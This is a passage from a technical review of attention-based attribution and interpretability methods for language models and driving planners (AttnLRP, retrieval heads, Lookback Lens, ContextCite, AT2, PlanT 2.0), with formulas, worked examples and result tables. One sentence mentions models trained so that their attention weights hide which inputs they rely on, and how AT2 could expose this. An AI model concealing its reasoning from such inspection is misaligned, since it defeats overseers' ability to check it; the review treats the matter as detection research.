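The value entry $V_{jp}$ receives the same terms, summed over the query steps *i* instead of over *p*. If a head has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two positions whose values are the single numbers 2 and −1, its output is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the output's relevance is also 0.8, the weight and value at the first position get 0.6 each, and those at the second get −0.2 each.

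The values' share continues down to the layer below. The weights' share has to pass through the softmax to the scores $s_j$, and from there to the queries and keys. AttnLRP's rule for this step is

$$R(s_j) = s_j\left(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_m R(A_{im})\right)$$

AttnLRP can therefore credit a token that mattered by directing attention to other tokens, an effect that RETAIN's formula left out. But adding the same constant to every score changes the relevances, even though it leaves the softmax weights unchanged. This happens because the rule measures each score against zero, which has no special meaning in a softmax. For example, scores of 0.41 and 0 produce weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and relevances of about 0.15 and 0. Adding 1 to both scores produces the same weights but changes the relevances to 0.51 and −0.36.

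In practice, nobody has to apply these rules one at a time. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses an AttnLRP-style method on forecasting models, describes a shortcut that computes the relevance of the whole input *x* for an output *z* in one backward pass:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde\nabla_x z$$

The tilde means the backward pass uses modified gradients at activation functions, attention and normalisation. For text, summing the entries of a token's vector gives one signed score per token. LRP used to need separate code for each type of model, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version that works directly on the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients.

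### Recent comparisons and Grad-ELLM

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 methods on five text-classification datasets. They measured comprehensiveness, under a different name, by masking the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of the tokens and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table shows six of the methods. The last row is their own, which runs attention flow with gradient-weighted attention as the capacities.

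| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention flow, with penalty | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020) | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Gradient-weighted flow | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

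Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and also on four of five when the lowest-scoring tokens were masked. Its success on the verb task therefore doesn't carry over to these classifiers. Every gradient-based method in the table beat raw attention on all five datasets.

Gradient-weighted flow had the highest score on every dataset except Yelp, where the partial form of LRP from 2019 led with 0.443. Its lead over the best method from other researchers was large only on IMDB, and was between 0.005 and 0.022 on the other three datasets.

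Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan proposed alongside their corrected removal test, adapts gradient-weighted attention to models that generate text. To explain the next token, it takes the gradient *g* of that token's score with respect to the attention output at the last position. In each layer, input token *j* then gets the score

$$H_j = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_j\,(g \cdot v_j)\right)$$

This is the weight-times-gradient product from above, but $\lambda_j$ is the query–key score, rescaled so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Huang and Chan use this instead of the attention weight because softmax tends to concentrate weight on a few tokens, and they want similar but less attended tokens to count too. They then add up the resulting scores from a chosen number of layers.

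Grad-ELLM adds up layers instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't solve the problem of mixing. In the example with a, b and y, any influence that travelled from a through b would count as b's.

On the model where Grad-ELLM had the average comprehensiveness of 0.919 reported earlier, its lead came from one of the five datasets, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, below the 0.567 for plain attention from the last layer. On the other model, it led the next method by only 0.003. On sufficiency, it ranked seventh out of nine methods on both models.

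The rescaled scores may also worsen the ranking of tokens. Huang and Chan tested how readily removing tokens flips a classification, using a measure where higher is better. On Llama, Grad-ELLM scored 0.269 with rescaled scores and 0.284 with ordinary attention weights, while last-layer attention scored 0.276. Ordinary weights also gave Grad-ELLM a better ranking when they added tokens to an empty input instead of removing them. On Mistral, the choice made almost no difference.

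### The cost of a backward pass

Huang and Chan timed the methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.31 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing, which erases each token in turn | 45.20 |

A plain gradient method took about twice as long as reading off attention weights, which is plausible because it adds one backward pass to the forward pass. Grad-ELLM's time looks surprisingly low, since it needs gradients too, but its backward pass can stop early when it uses only the top layers, and the competing methods ran in a general-purpose library that may have slowed them down. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026), a study of a driving model, tested rollout and two simpler sums but left out gradient methods because of the extra computation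 and delay, and even a short delay can matter in a moving car.

A backward pass also needs more memory, because it uses intermediate results that an ordinary run can discard after each layer. Gradient-weighted rollout needs the attention weights and their gradients for every head and layer. Storing these is easy for a 512-token classifier, but in the earlier example with 8,192 tokens, the gradients would double the memory from 137 GB to about 274 GB if a program stored everything in full. AttnLRP doesn't multiply attention matrices together and needs only the modified gradient at the input.

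Each backward pass explains a single number, so one pass is enough for the log-probability of a whole answer. Explaining each of 100 answer tokens separately requires 100 backward passes, while one forward pass provides the attention weights for all of them.

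## Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over heads can hide the few that fetch the content an answer depends on. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,024 heads each give a weight of 0.8 to the passage that contains the answer, and the other 974 give it zero. That passage's average weight is then about 0.04. An irrelevant passage that gets only 0.05 from each of those 974 heads averages about 0.05, so it ranks higher.

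Gradients and relevance propagation recompute every head's effect for each answer. Identifying the informative heads once and reusing the result would take less computation, but this only works if heads keep the same role across texts.

### Heads that copy from the context

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found heads that do keep their role. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could only answer by repeating the sentence. A head copies a token if it gives its largest weight to a token in the needle and the model is generating that same token. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head *h* copies, its retrieval score is

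$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, for models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly 0, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. In a long-context version of Llama 2-7B, 12 heads were active in every test, while weaker ones were active only for certain texts or certain parts of the needle.

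They then tested whether the models depended on retrieval heads by disabling, or masking, them. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked (about 5% of all heads), every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1%, while masking other heads at random made no significant difference. But when models answered exam and mathematics questions without writing out their reasoning, masking either kind of head had little effect, presumably because the answers came from what the models had learned in training. Retrieval heads are therefore much more informative about answers that draw on the context than about other answers.

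Retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between models from different families. A list of useful heads could therefore probably be reused for a fine-tuned version of the same model, but a model from another family needs its own list.

However, the copying criterion can miss heads that find relevant content when the model paraphrases or reasons about a passage, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. The paper also cites evidence that heads chosen this way generalise poorly across domains. Researchers must also choose the threshold, which *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats as a setting to tune. Averaging over the selected heads would give a head that copies a tenth of the needle the same weight as one that copies all of it.

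### Heads that reveal hallucinations

A method can instead learn how much each head should count. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did this to detect hallucinations, meaning statements in an answer that the supplied text doesn't support. For every head, they compared the average weight on a token of the context with the average weight on a token the model had already written:

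$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

If a head gives a total attention weight of 0.6 to 300 context tokens and 0.4 to 20 new ones, the averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio of the context average to their sum is 0.09. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and trained a logistic regression, which learns one coefficient per head, to separate correct stretches from hallucinated ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the training answers, and GPT-4o labelled the hallucinations. GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement 97% of the time in a check on 70 summaries.

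They compared this detector with ones trained on the model's hidden states, which contain far more numbers. The table gives the AUROC, the percentage of cases in which a detector scores a random correct stretch above a random hallucinated one (50 is chance). The detectors divided the text into windows of eight tokens, with no information about where the hallucinations began.

| Detector | Trained and tested on questions | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
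|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 87.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 97.3 | 57.7 | 58.8 |

The hidden-state detector was better on the task it had been trained for, but the lookback ratios transferred better to a new one. When the hallucinated stretches were marked in advance, the lookback ratios scored 85.3 against the hidden-state detector's 83.6 in one direction of transfer, but 82.0 against 84.7 in the other, so the paper's claim that they transfer consistently better is too strong. The results still suggest that a small set of attention features can be easier to reuse than a richer description of the model's state.

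A lookback ratio doesn't distinguish between sources, because it puts the whole context into one number. To rank sources, a method needs training data about the influence of each one.

### Surrogates fitted to one answer

ContextCite obtains such data by removing random sets of sources, but only for the answer it is explaining. It fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates how the language model responds to removals. If *v* lists which sources remain (1 for kept, 0 for removed) and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, the surrogate is

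$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side is the logit of the probability. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which suits a sum badly, while logits have no such limits. The weight $w_i$ becomes the score of source *i*. Here is an example with two sources:

| Sources kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1 only | 0.88 | 1.99 |
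| 2 only | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

The best-fitting weights are 4.06 for source 1 and 0.33 for source 2. With two sources, anyone can try all four combinations. But in the earlier example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 removals, which is too few to determine 98 weights by ordinary regression. They therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights:

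$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(b + w\cdot v_j - \text{logit} f(v_j)\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. This fits how the models used context in summarisation and question answering, where only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more, even in long contexts.

ContextCite still performed well in 2026, when Trinh and colleagues measured its LDS at between 0.77 and 0.94 across three models and two question-answering datasets (MS MARCO and Natural Questions).

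Most of the computation goes into running the language model again for every removal. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) tries to make better use of a fixed number of runs with a bandit algorithm, which gives more trials to options that have looked promising so far. But every new answer still needs its own removals, because a weight for sentence 12 of one article is useless for any other article.

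### One coefficient per head

The variant of the plain sum with learned head coefficients, mentioned earlier, is called AT2 (Attribution with Attention). Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same kind of surrogate but learn a weight for each head instead of each source. These weights can be reused across prompts because the heads, unlike the sources, stay the same.

A source's score is the sum of the per-head attention totals described earlier, here written $a_{lh}(s)$ for source *s* and head *h* of layer *l*, each multiplied by the head's coefficient $\theta_{lh}$:

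$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Suppose a model has two heads with these weights on the two sources:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Coefficients 0.9 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Source 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Source 2 ranks first in the average because head 2 gives it so much weight. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0, head 2 no longer counts, and source 1 ranks first.

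AT2 learns the coefficients by comparing predictions with the effects of removals. To predict the effect of keeping some of the sources, it adds up their scores, as in the LDS. The attention weights all come from the original run with the full context, and the removals only provide the values to predict. If the two sources in this example are the ones in the removal table, the predictions are:

| Sources kept | Logit of the answer | Prediction from the average | Prediction from 0.9 and 0 |
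|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 1 only | 1.99 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 only | −1.73 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Neither | −2.20 | 0 | 0 |

Training maximises the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the logits, which is 1 when one list is an exact linear function of the other with a positive slope. The correlation is 0.62 for the average and 0.99 for the coefficients 0.9 and 0, so training would move from the average towards those coefficients. AT2 starts with equal coefficients for all heads and trains for 1,000 steps, each with a batch of 512 examples and one randomly chosen sentence from each answer. Every removal drops each source with probability 1/2.

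Multiplying all the predictions by ten doesn't change a correlation, so AT2's scores have no unit. ContextCite's weight of 4.06 means that source 1 raises the logit by about 4.06, but an AT2 score of 0.45 only has meaning relative to the other scores for the same answer. The same cut-off may therefore mark different amounts of influence in different answers.

Coefficients can be negative, so AT2 can give a source a negative score, which a plain sum cannot do. In this example, if head 1's coefficient is 0.9, the best fit would set head 2's to about −0.07. But a head's coefficient has the same sign for every source, so if a head gives weight both to a source that helps an answer and to one that hurts it, the coefficient pushes both scores in the same direction.

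Once training is finished, scoring a new answer takes only its attention weights and no removals.

### What AT2 costs and how well it works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples per dataset with 32 removals per example, which took about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes. A surrogate fitted to one answer with 32 removals needs 32 passes, so the training saves computation only after roughly 2,000 answers. Each set of coefficients works for only one language model, but Cohen-Wang's software package, *AT2*, includes ready-made coefficients for a few popular models.

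They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also tested how the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, depend on its earlier reasoning. They used 400 test examples from each dataset and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS.

AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient method on both measures, and about as well as surrogates fitted to each answer with many removals. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Average attention therefore failed in that model mostly because of how it combined the heads, since the same attention weights gave good results with different coefficients.

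Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions also worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. The location of the useful heads varied by model. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly. A rule such as "use the last layer" or "use the middle layers" would therefore miss many useful heads in some models.

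The comparison with gradients is of limited value because the gradient method adds up the absolute values of a source's gradients, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes but ignores their direction. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP use more information, and AT2 might have a smaller lead over them. The LDS also favours AT2, since both use random removals. The top-5 drop is a somewhat more independent test because it removes the highest-scoring sources together, which random removals rarely do.

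In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to shorten the context. HotpotQA supplies several passages for each question, but only two contain the information needed to answer it. The model answered once with all the passages, AT2 scored them, and the model answered again with only the top few. Across 4,000 questions, the second answers had a higher F1 score than the first. AT2 also improved the answers more than average attention or per-answer surrogates with 32 removals did. However, its coefficients were trained on HotpotQA itself, so this test favours AT2.

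Better answers aren't direct evidence of faithful scores, though. If a misleading passage caused a wrong answer, a faithful method should give that passage a high score and so keep it in the shortened context. Pruning improves answers when the model has mostly used the right passages and the others were a distraction. A method that ignored the model and picked passages relevant to the question would also improve answers.

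### Learning from people's markings

The training signal can also come from human annotations instead of removals. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark as the reason for a classification. For each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, ExpNet takes the attention weight a token gives to the summary token and the weight it receives from it, which makes 24 features per token. These features pass through 16 hidden units to a single output, so the network has only 417 learned numbers.

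Mihaila used three tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). People had marked the important words for HateXplain, while a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked most of the training data for the other two. Two people annotated the test sentences for those. For each task, ExpNet trained only on the other two. The table shows how well its choice of words agreed with the human markings (F1):

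| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best existing method for each task | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks, even though it was never trained on the task it was tested on. But on CoLA, choosing words at random scored higher than every existing method. The test required those methods to mark 15 tokens per sentence, which may be most of a short sentence, while the random baseline and ExpNet could mark fewer. The 31% improvement Mihaila reports over the best existing method on CoLA is therefore partly due to the scoring procedure. The improvement over random choice is 21%, and the lower end of ExpNet's confidence interval (0.389) is barely above the random score.

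Mihaila argues that testing explanations by their agreement with people is more principled than removing words, because removal creates unnatural inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against testing by human agreement applies here, since the human markings are the same whichever model made the prediction. ExpNet also trains only on texts that BERT classified correctly, so it learns little about BERT's attention when it misclassifies a text. Mihaila acknowledges that ExpNet's outputs are "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns", not ground truth.

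One of the paper's own experiments shows that attention weights can help predict what people would mark without affecting the model's answer. On HateXplain, ExpNet did best (0.503) when it used only the weights that the words give to the summary token. As explained earlier, those weights can't affect the classification in BERT's last layer, yet they predicted the human markings better than the weights that do feed into the decision (0.484). They probably reflect something that the earlier layers had already computed about the words.

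### Three heads may be enough

Adding more heads doesn't always help. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, looked for heads that separate the essential steps of a model's reasoning from the redundant ones. They took 300 fairly easy mathematics questions and had three language models label the steps in two small reasoning models' solutions, keeping only the steps on which all three agreed. The score of a step in one head is the attention it receives from the final solution, summed over the solution's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the step. They then counted how often an essential step scored higher than a redundant one:

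$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the essential step scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of an essential and a redundant step}}$$

If a solution has three essential and two redundant steps, there are six ways to pair an essential step with a redundant one, and a head that gets five of these pairs right has an accuracy of 83%. Most heads scored at or below 50%, the accuracy expected by chance. A few scored above 90%, and the best head reached 95% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 96% in the one with 7 billion.

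Nie and colleagues averaged the scores of several heads, choosing them either by their individual accuracy or one at a time by how much each improved the combination. Accuracy rose slightly with the first few heads, then levelled off or fell, and they settled on three. The best head alone was already 95% or 96% accurate, which left little to gain, and the average gave weaker heads the same weight as the best one.

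This is consistent with AT2, which uses all the heads but can give weak ones a coefficient near zero. Dividing steps into two groups is also an easier task than predicting how much an answer depends on each of 100 sentences, and different sentences may involve different heads. For a rough division, a few heads and a small labelled set may be enough, without any of AT2's removals.

The labels describe what a solution needs, which isn't necessarily what the model used. Nie and colleagues therefore also tested the best head's scores on harder problems from a mathematics competition. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted 30% of the steps, and had the model write a new solution. Deleting the highest-scoring steps made correct solutions less likely, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones had little effect. This supports the ranking as a measure of influence, although the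 test compares large groups of steps and so provides little evidence about the order within them.

### Explanation or prediction

If influence means the effect of removing a source, a score that predicts this effect on new texts is a good attribution, however the method arrived at it. On this view, AT2 gives the kind of explanation needed by someone looking for the sentence behind an error. It also leaves little room for a made-up explanation, because it has only one coefficient per head, fixed before it is applied to the answer, and everything else comes from the model's own run. AT2 offers some protection against models like the ones Pruthi and colleagues trained so that attention weights would not reveal which words the models rely on. If attention weights no longer predict the effects of removal in such a model, AT2 will do badly on test removals, and whoever trains AT2 can notice.

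The opposing view is that the coefficients describe a correlation and don't identify the heads that produced the answer. Suppose two heads always give the same weights to every source, but later layers don't use the output of one of them. Their coefficients start equal and receive the same updates during training, so they end equal. The source scores could still be correct, but anyone who read the coefficients as a list of the heads the model needs would be wrong about one of the two. This is a practical concern, because ExpNet succeeded with weights that can't affect the decision. To find out whether the model needs a head, an experimenter has to disable it, as Wu and colleagues did with retrieval heads.

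I think the first answer is right about rankings of sources and the second about claims concerning the model's internal workings.

Even as predictions, the scores have limits that better coefficients can't remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that the model computes its attention weights before it chooses a word, so the weights relate to all the candidate words. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably draws on sources for both. For a one-word answer, AT2 gives the same scores whichever of the two words the model writes, although removing the source for "dog" could make "cat" more likely. Per-answer surrogates can detect this effect because they measure the probability of the word the model wrote.

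AT2 also ignores interactions between sources, so it can't show that either of two passages would have been enough on its own. Its coefficients reflect the texts in its training set, so if a model handles an unusual prompt with different heads, the scores may be wrong without any visible sign. Removing the top few sources and measuring the answer's probability again would often reveal the problem, and takes only one more forward pass.

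## Ranking road users in a driving model

A driving planner that takes whole objects as input avoids several difficulties that arise with text. Each vehicle occupies a single key step, so summing and averaging its attention weights give the same score. Removing a vehicle also leaves an ordinary traffic scene, whereas a sentence is often broken once a word is deleted.

### PlanT and the driver that knows of only one car

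*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) is such a planner for CARLA, a driving simulator. Its input is a list of nearby vehicles and segments of the route ahead. Six numbers describe each item: two for position, one for orientation, two for size, and one for a vehicle's speed or a segment's place in the route. A Transformer processes these items together with a summary token like BERT's. A small recurrent network then uses the summary token's final vector to compute four waypoints, the positions the car should reach at the next four time steps. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that has information PlanT lacks, such as what the other vehicles are about to do.

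To find the vehicle that matters most, Renz and colleagues add up the summary token's attention weights for each vehicle *o* over all layers and heads:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_l \sum_h A[l,h,\text{summary},o]$$

They tested this score by running the rule-based driver with only the top-ranked vehicle in its input and measuring what share of its usual driving score it kept. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. They compared PlanT with PlanCNN, a planner that receives the same information as an image and has no attention weights. For PlanCNN, they removed one vehicle at a time and ranked each by how far the planned waypoints moved.

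| How the single vehicle was chosen | Share of driving score kept |
|---|---|
| PlanT, summed attention | 96.8% |
| PlanCNN, removal | 82.8% |
| Nearest vehicle | 29.1% |

Knowing about the vehicle with PlanT's highest attention score was usually enough to drive safely, even when other vehicles were closer. When the car was merging, for example, the highest score went to vehicles approaching from behind. In some failures, it went to an irrelevant vehicle very close behind the car. The test suits rankings that put one vehicle clearly first, because the rule-based driver brakes for only one vehicle at a time.

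This test measures how useful a ranking is for safe driving, not how much each vehicle influences PlanT, whose waypoints are not used. Removal measures a vehicle's influence on PlanCNN directly, yet the removal ranking for PlanCNN scored 14 points lower than the attention ranking for PlanT. A faithful ranking can still score poorly. If PlanCNN brakes for the wrong car, the ranking puts that car first, and the rule-based driver may then hit the car PlanCNN should have braked for. Removing vehicles from PlanT's own input would have shown whether its attention matched its behaviour, but Renz and colleagues ranked PlanT's vehicles only by attention.

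Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. Licensed drivers watched 409 short bird's-eye videos of simulated traffic and marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for. The researchers scored each ranking by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect ranking. PlanT's attention scored 0.572, while ranking objects by distance scored 0.630. A method that also checks whether a vehicle would become dangerous if it suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes scored 0.710.

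Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this work as evidence that attention can be an accurate guide to safety-related relevance, but ranking vehicles by distance matched the human markings better. Distance was by far the worst method in the test with the rule-based driver, so the two tests measure different things. People mark cars that might become dangerous, including ones that have no effect on the current plan. This may be why ranking vehicles by the effect of removing them from the input of another driving model, LAV, agreed even less with the human markings (0.466).

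Other researchers use attention maps of driving models without any such test. Huynh and Nguyen (2024), in *SoftCTRL*, found that a model trained by imitation attended almost only to its own car's past positions. Models also trained by trial and error spread their attention over other vehicles, lanes and crossings, and Huynh and Nguyen describe these models as more trustworthy. Their best model collided in fewer test scenes than the imitation model (about 15 against 25 out of 100) but strayed far from the recorded route in more (about 13 against 9). They didn't remove any vehicles to test whether the wider attention made a difference.

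### PlanT 2.0 and its shortcuts

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) extended the planner to pedestrians, static obstacles, emergency vehicles, traffic lights and stop signs. The model now computes steering and speed separately, using 20 path points spaced one metre apart for steering and 8 waypoints spaced a quarter of a second apart for speed. It learned from about 500,000 scenes driven by PDM-Lite, another rule-based driver. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes, its driving score was 92.4, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite. On CARLA's long validation routes, however, it scored less than half as much as PDM-Lite on a similar scale.

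PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as input, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move or delete them and watch the plan change. When they deleted the cones from a construction site but left the warning sign in the road, the model no longer steered around it. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the model still swerved. In other scenes, the car had to wait behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic. When they turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had already begun to pull out, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the oncoming cars.

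A faithful ranking for PlanT 2.0 would therefore put the cones above the warning sign, and it might put oncoming cars near the bottom just when they are most dangerous. Such a ranking would help a developer find faults, but it would be a bad basis for deciding which objects the car's sensors don't need to track.

### Removing each object in turn

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention weights with the behaviour of the planner, PlanT 2.0. Their version has 8 layers with 8 heads each and 41.4 million parameters. They simulated more than 80,000 scenes on two CARLA maps, with PlanT 2.0 driving one car and the traffic simulator SUMO moving the others. In each scene, they removed one object at a time and recorded how much the planned speed and path changed.

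Some change occurs even when nothing is missing, because PlanT 2.0 is sensitive to the order in which the objects are listed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured this effect in separate simulations and used its 99th percentile as a noise floor: 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path. The relevance of object *o* is the larger of the two changes, each divided by its floor:

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}} - v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

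Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned speed with all objects present, $v_o$ is the planned speed without object *o*, and $\text{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between corresponding points of the two paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. If removing a slow car ahead raises the planned speed from 5 to 8 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 m, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant with a score of 1.5. Because $R_o$ is the larger of the two ratios, an object can be relevant even if it affects only speed or only steering.

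The thresholds for counting an object as relevant are high. A speed change of 2.0 m/s is 7.2 km/h, so an object that makes the car slow down by 6 km/h counts as irrelevant. If attention ranks that object first, the study records a false alarm, even though the object may have had a real effect.

Chance could also make irrelevant objects look relevant. If removals caused as much random variation as reordering does, on average 0.2 to 0.4 of the objects in a scene with 20 irrelevant ones would exceed one of the floors by chance. The real rate is probably lower, since none of the scenes on straight single-lane roads had more than one relevant object.

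### Three attention scores and a cut-off

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared three ways of combining heads and layers. Last averages the heads of the last layer, Sum adds up all 64 heads, as the original PlanT did, and Rollout multiplies the layers' matrices to follow indirect paths. Each gives a number $A_{y,o}$ for how strongly output token *y* draws on object *o*. They then add up the rows of the output tokens that control the car, which are the third and fourth waypoints (the two that set the speed) and all 20 path points:

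$$A_o = \sum_{y \in \{w_3,\, w_4\}} A_{y,o} + \sum_{y \in \text{path}} A_{y,o}$$

In each head, each of these 22 output tokens distributes one unit of attention. With Sum, that makes 22 × 64 = 1,408 units per scene, some of which go to the map, the route and other output tokens rather than to objects. The path tokens distribute 1,280 units and the speed tokens 128, so steering has ten times the weight of speed, whereas the relevance measure weights them equally.

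This can hide an object that only makes the car brake. Suppose a slow car ahead affects only the speed and a parked van affects neither speed nor path, and they receive these average weights per head:

| | Each speed token | Each path token | Total over 22 tokens and 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | 0.20 | 0.03 | 64.0 |
| Parked van | 0.03 | 0.06 | 80.6 |

The speed tokens give the slow car almost seven times as much attention as the van, but the van has the higher total. Separate scores for the speed tokens and the path tokens would avoid this problem and would also show whether an object mattered for braking or for steering. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report only the combined score, so the size of the effect in their results is unknown.

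To turn scores into a decision, they look for a drop-off. They sort the objects by score and divide each score by the next one down. The first object whose ratio exceeds a threshold *β* is the last one to count as relevant, along with everything ranked above it. If no ratio exceeds *β*, the method flags nothing. For example, the scores 60, 50, 20 and 18 have ratios of 1.2, 2.5 and 1.1:

| Threshold | Objects flagged |
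|---|---|
| *β* = 1.1 | the first |
| *β* = 2.0 | the first two |
| *β* = 3.0 | none |

Raising the threshold can therefore increase the number of objects flagged in a scene, until that number drops abruptly to zero. A threshold just above 1 flags only the top object in almost every scene, which is close to how the original PlanT was used.

### How often attention found the relevant objects

Recall is averaged over the scenes with at least one relevant object. None of the three scores had perfect recall at any threshold, and all lost precision at the thresholds where recall was high. The Last score was worst on both measures at every threshold. Of the other two, Sum had higher recall and Rollout had higher precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this difference to the way rollout multiplies attention across layers, which gives higher scores to objects that get attention in many layers,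 while a sum also gives high scores to objects with a high weight in a few heads.

They break down the results for Sum by type of road, using the thresholds with the best recall (1.1) and the best precision (2.0). A scene counts as an intersection if the car is approaching one and is within 50 m of its centre.

| | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes each way |
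|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On a straight single-lane road, the relevant object is nearly always the car directly ahead, and that car tends to get the highest attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency comes from PDM-Lite, which sets its speed based on the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front. At intersections, the same tendency leads to errors. In one example, the highest attention went to a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection, while a car crossing the planned path was missed.

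On the simplest roads, attention weights identified the relevant car 98.3% of the time when there was one. Precision was only 27.9%, so most of the false alarms must come from scenes in which no object was relevant. The ranking is good on these roads, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked object matters. The ratio between two objects' scores can be large even if neither has any effect, for instance when one car is ahead at a safe distance and the other is far behind. Precision also depends on how many scenes contain a relevant object, which probably explains part of the higher figures at intersections.

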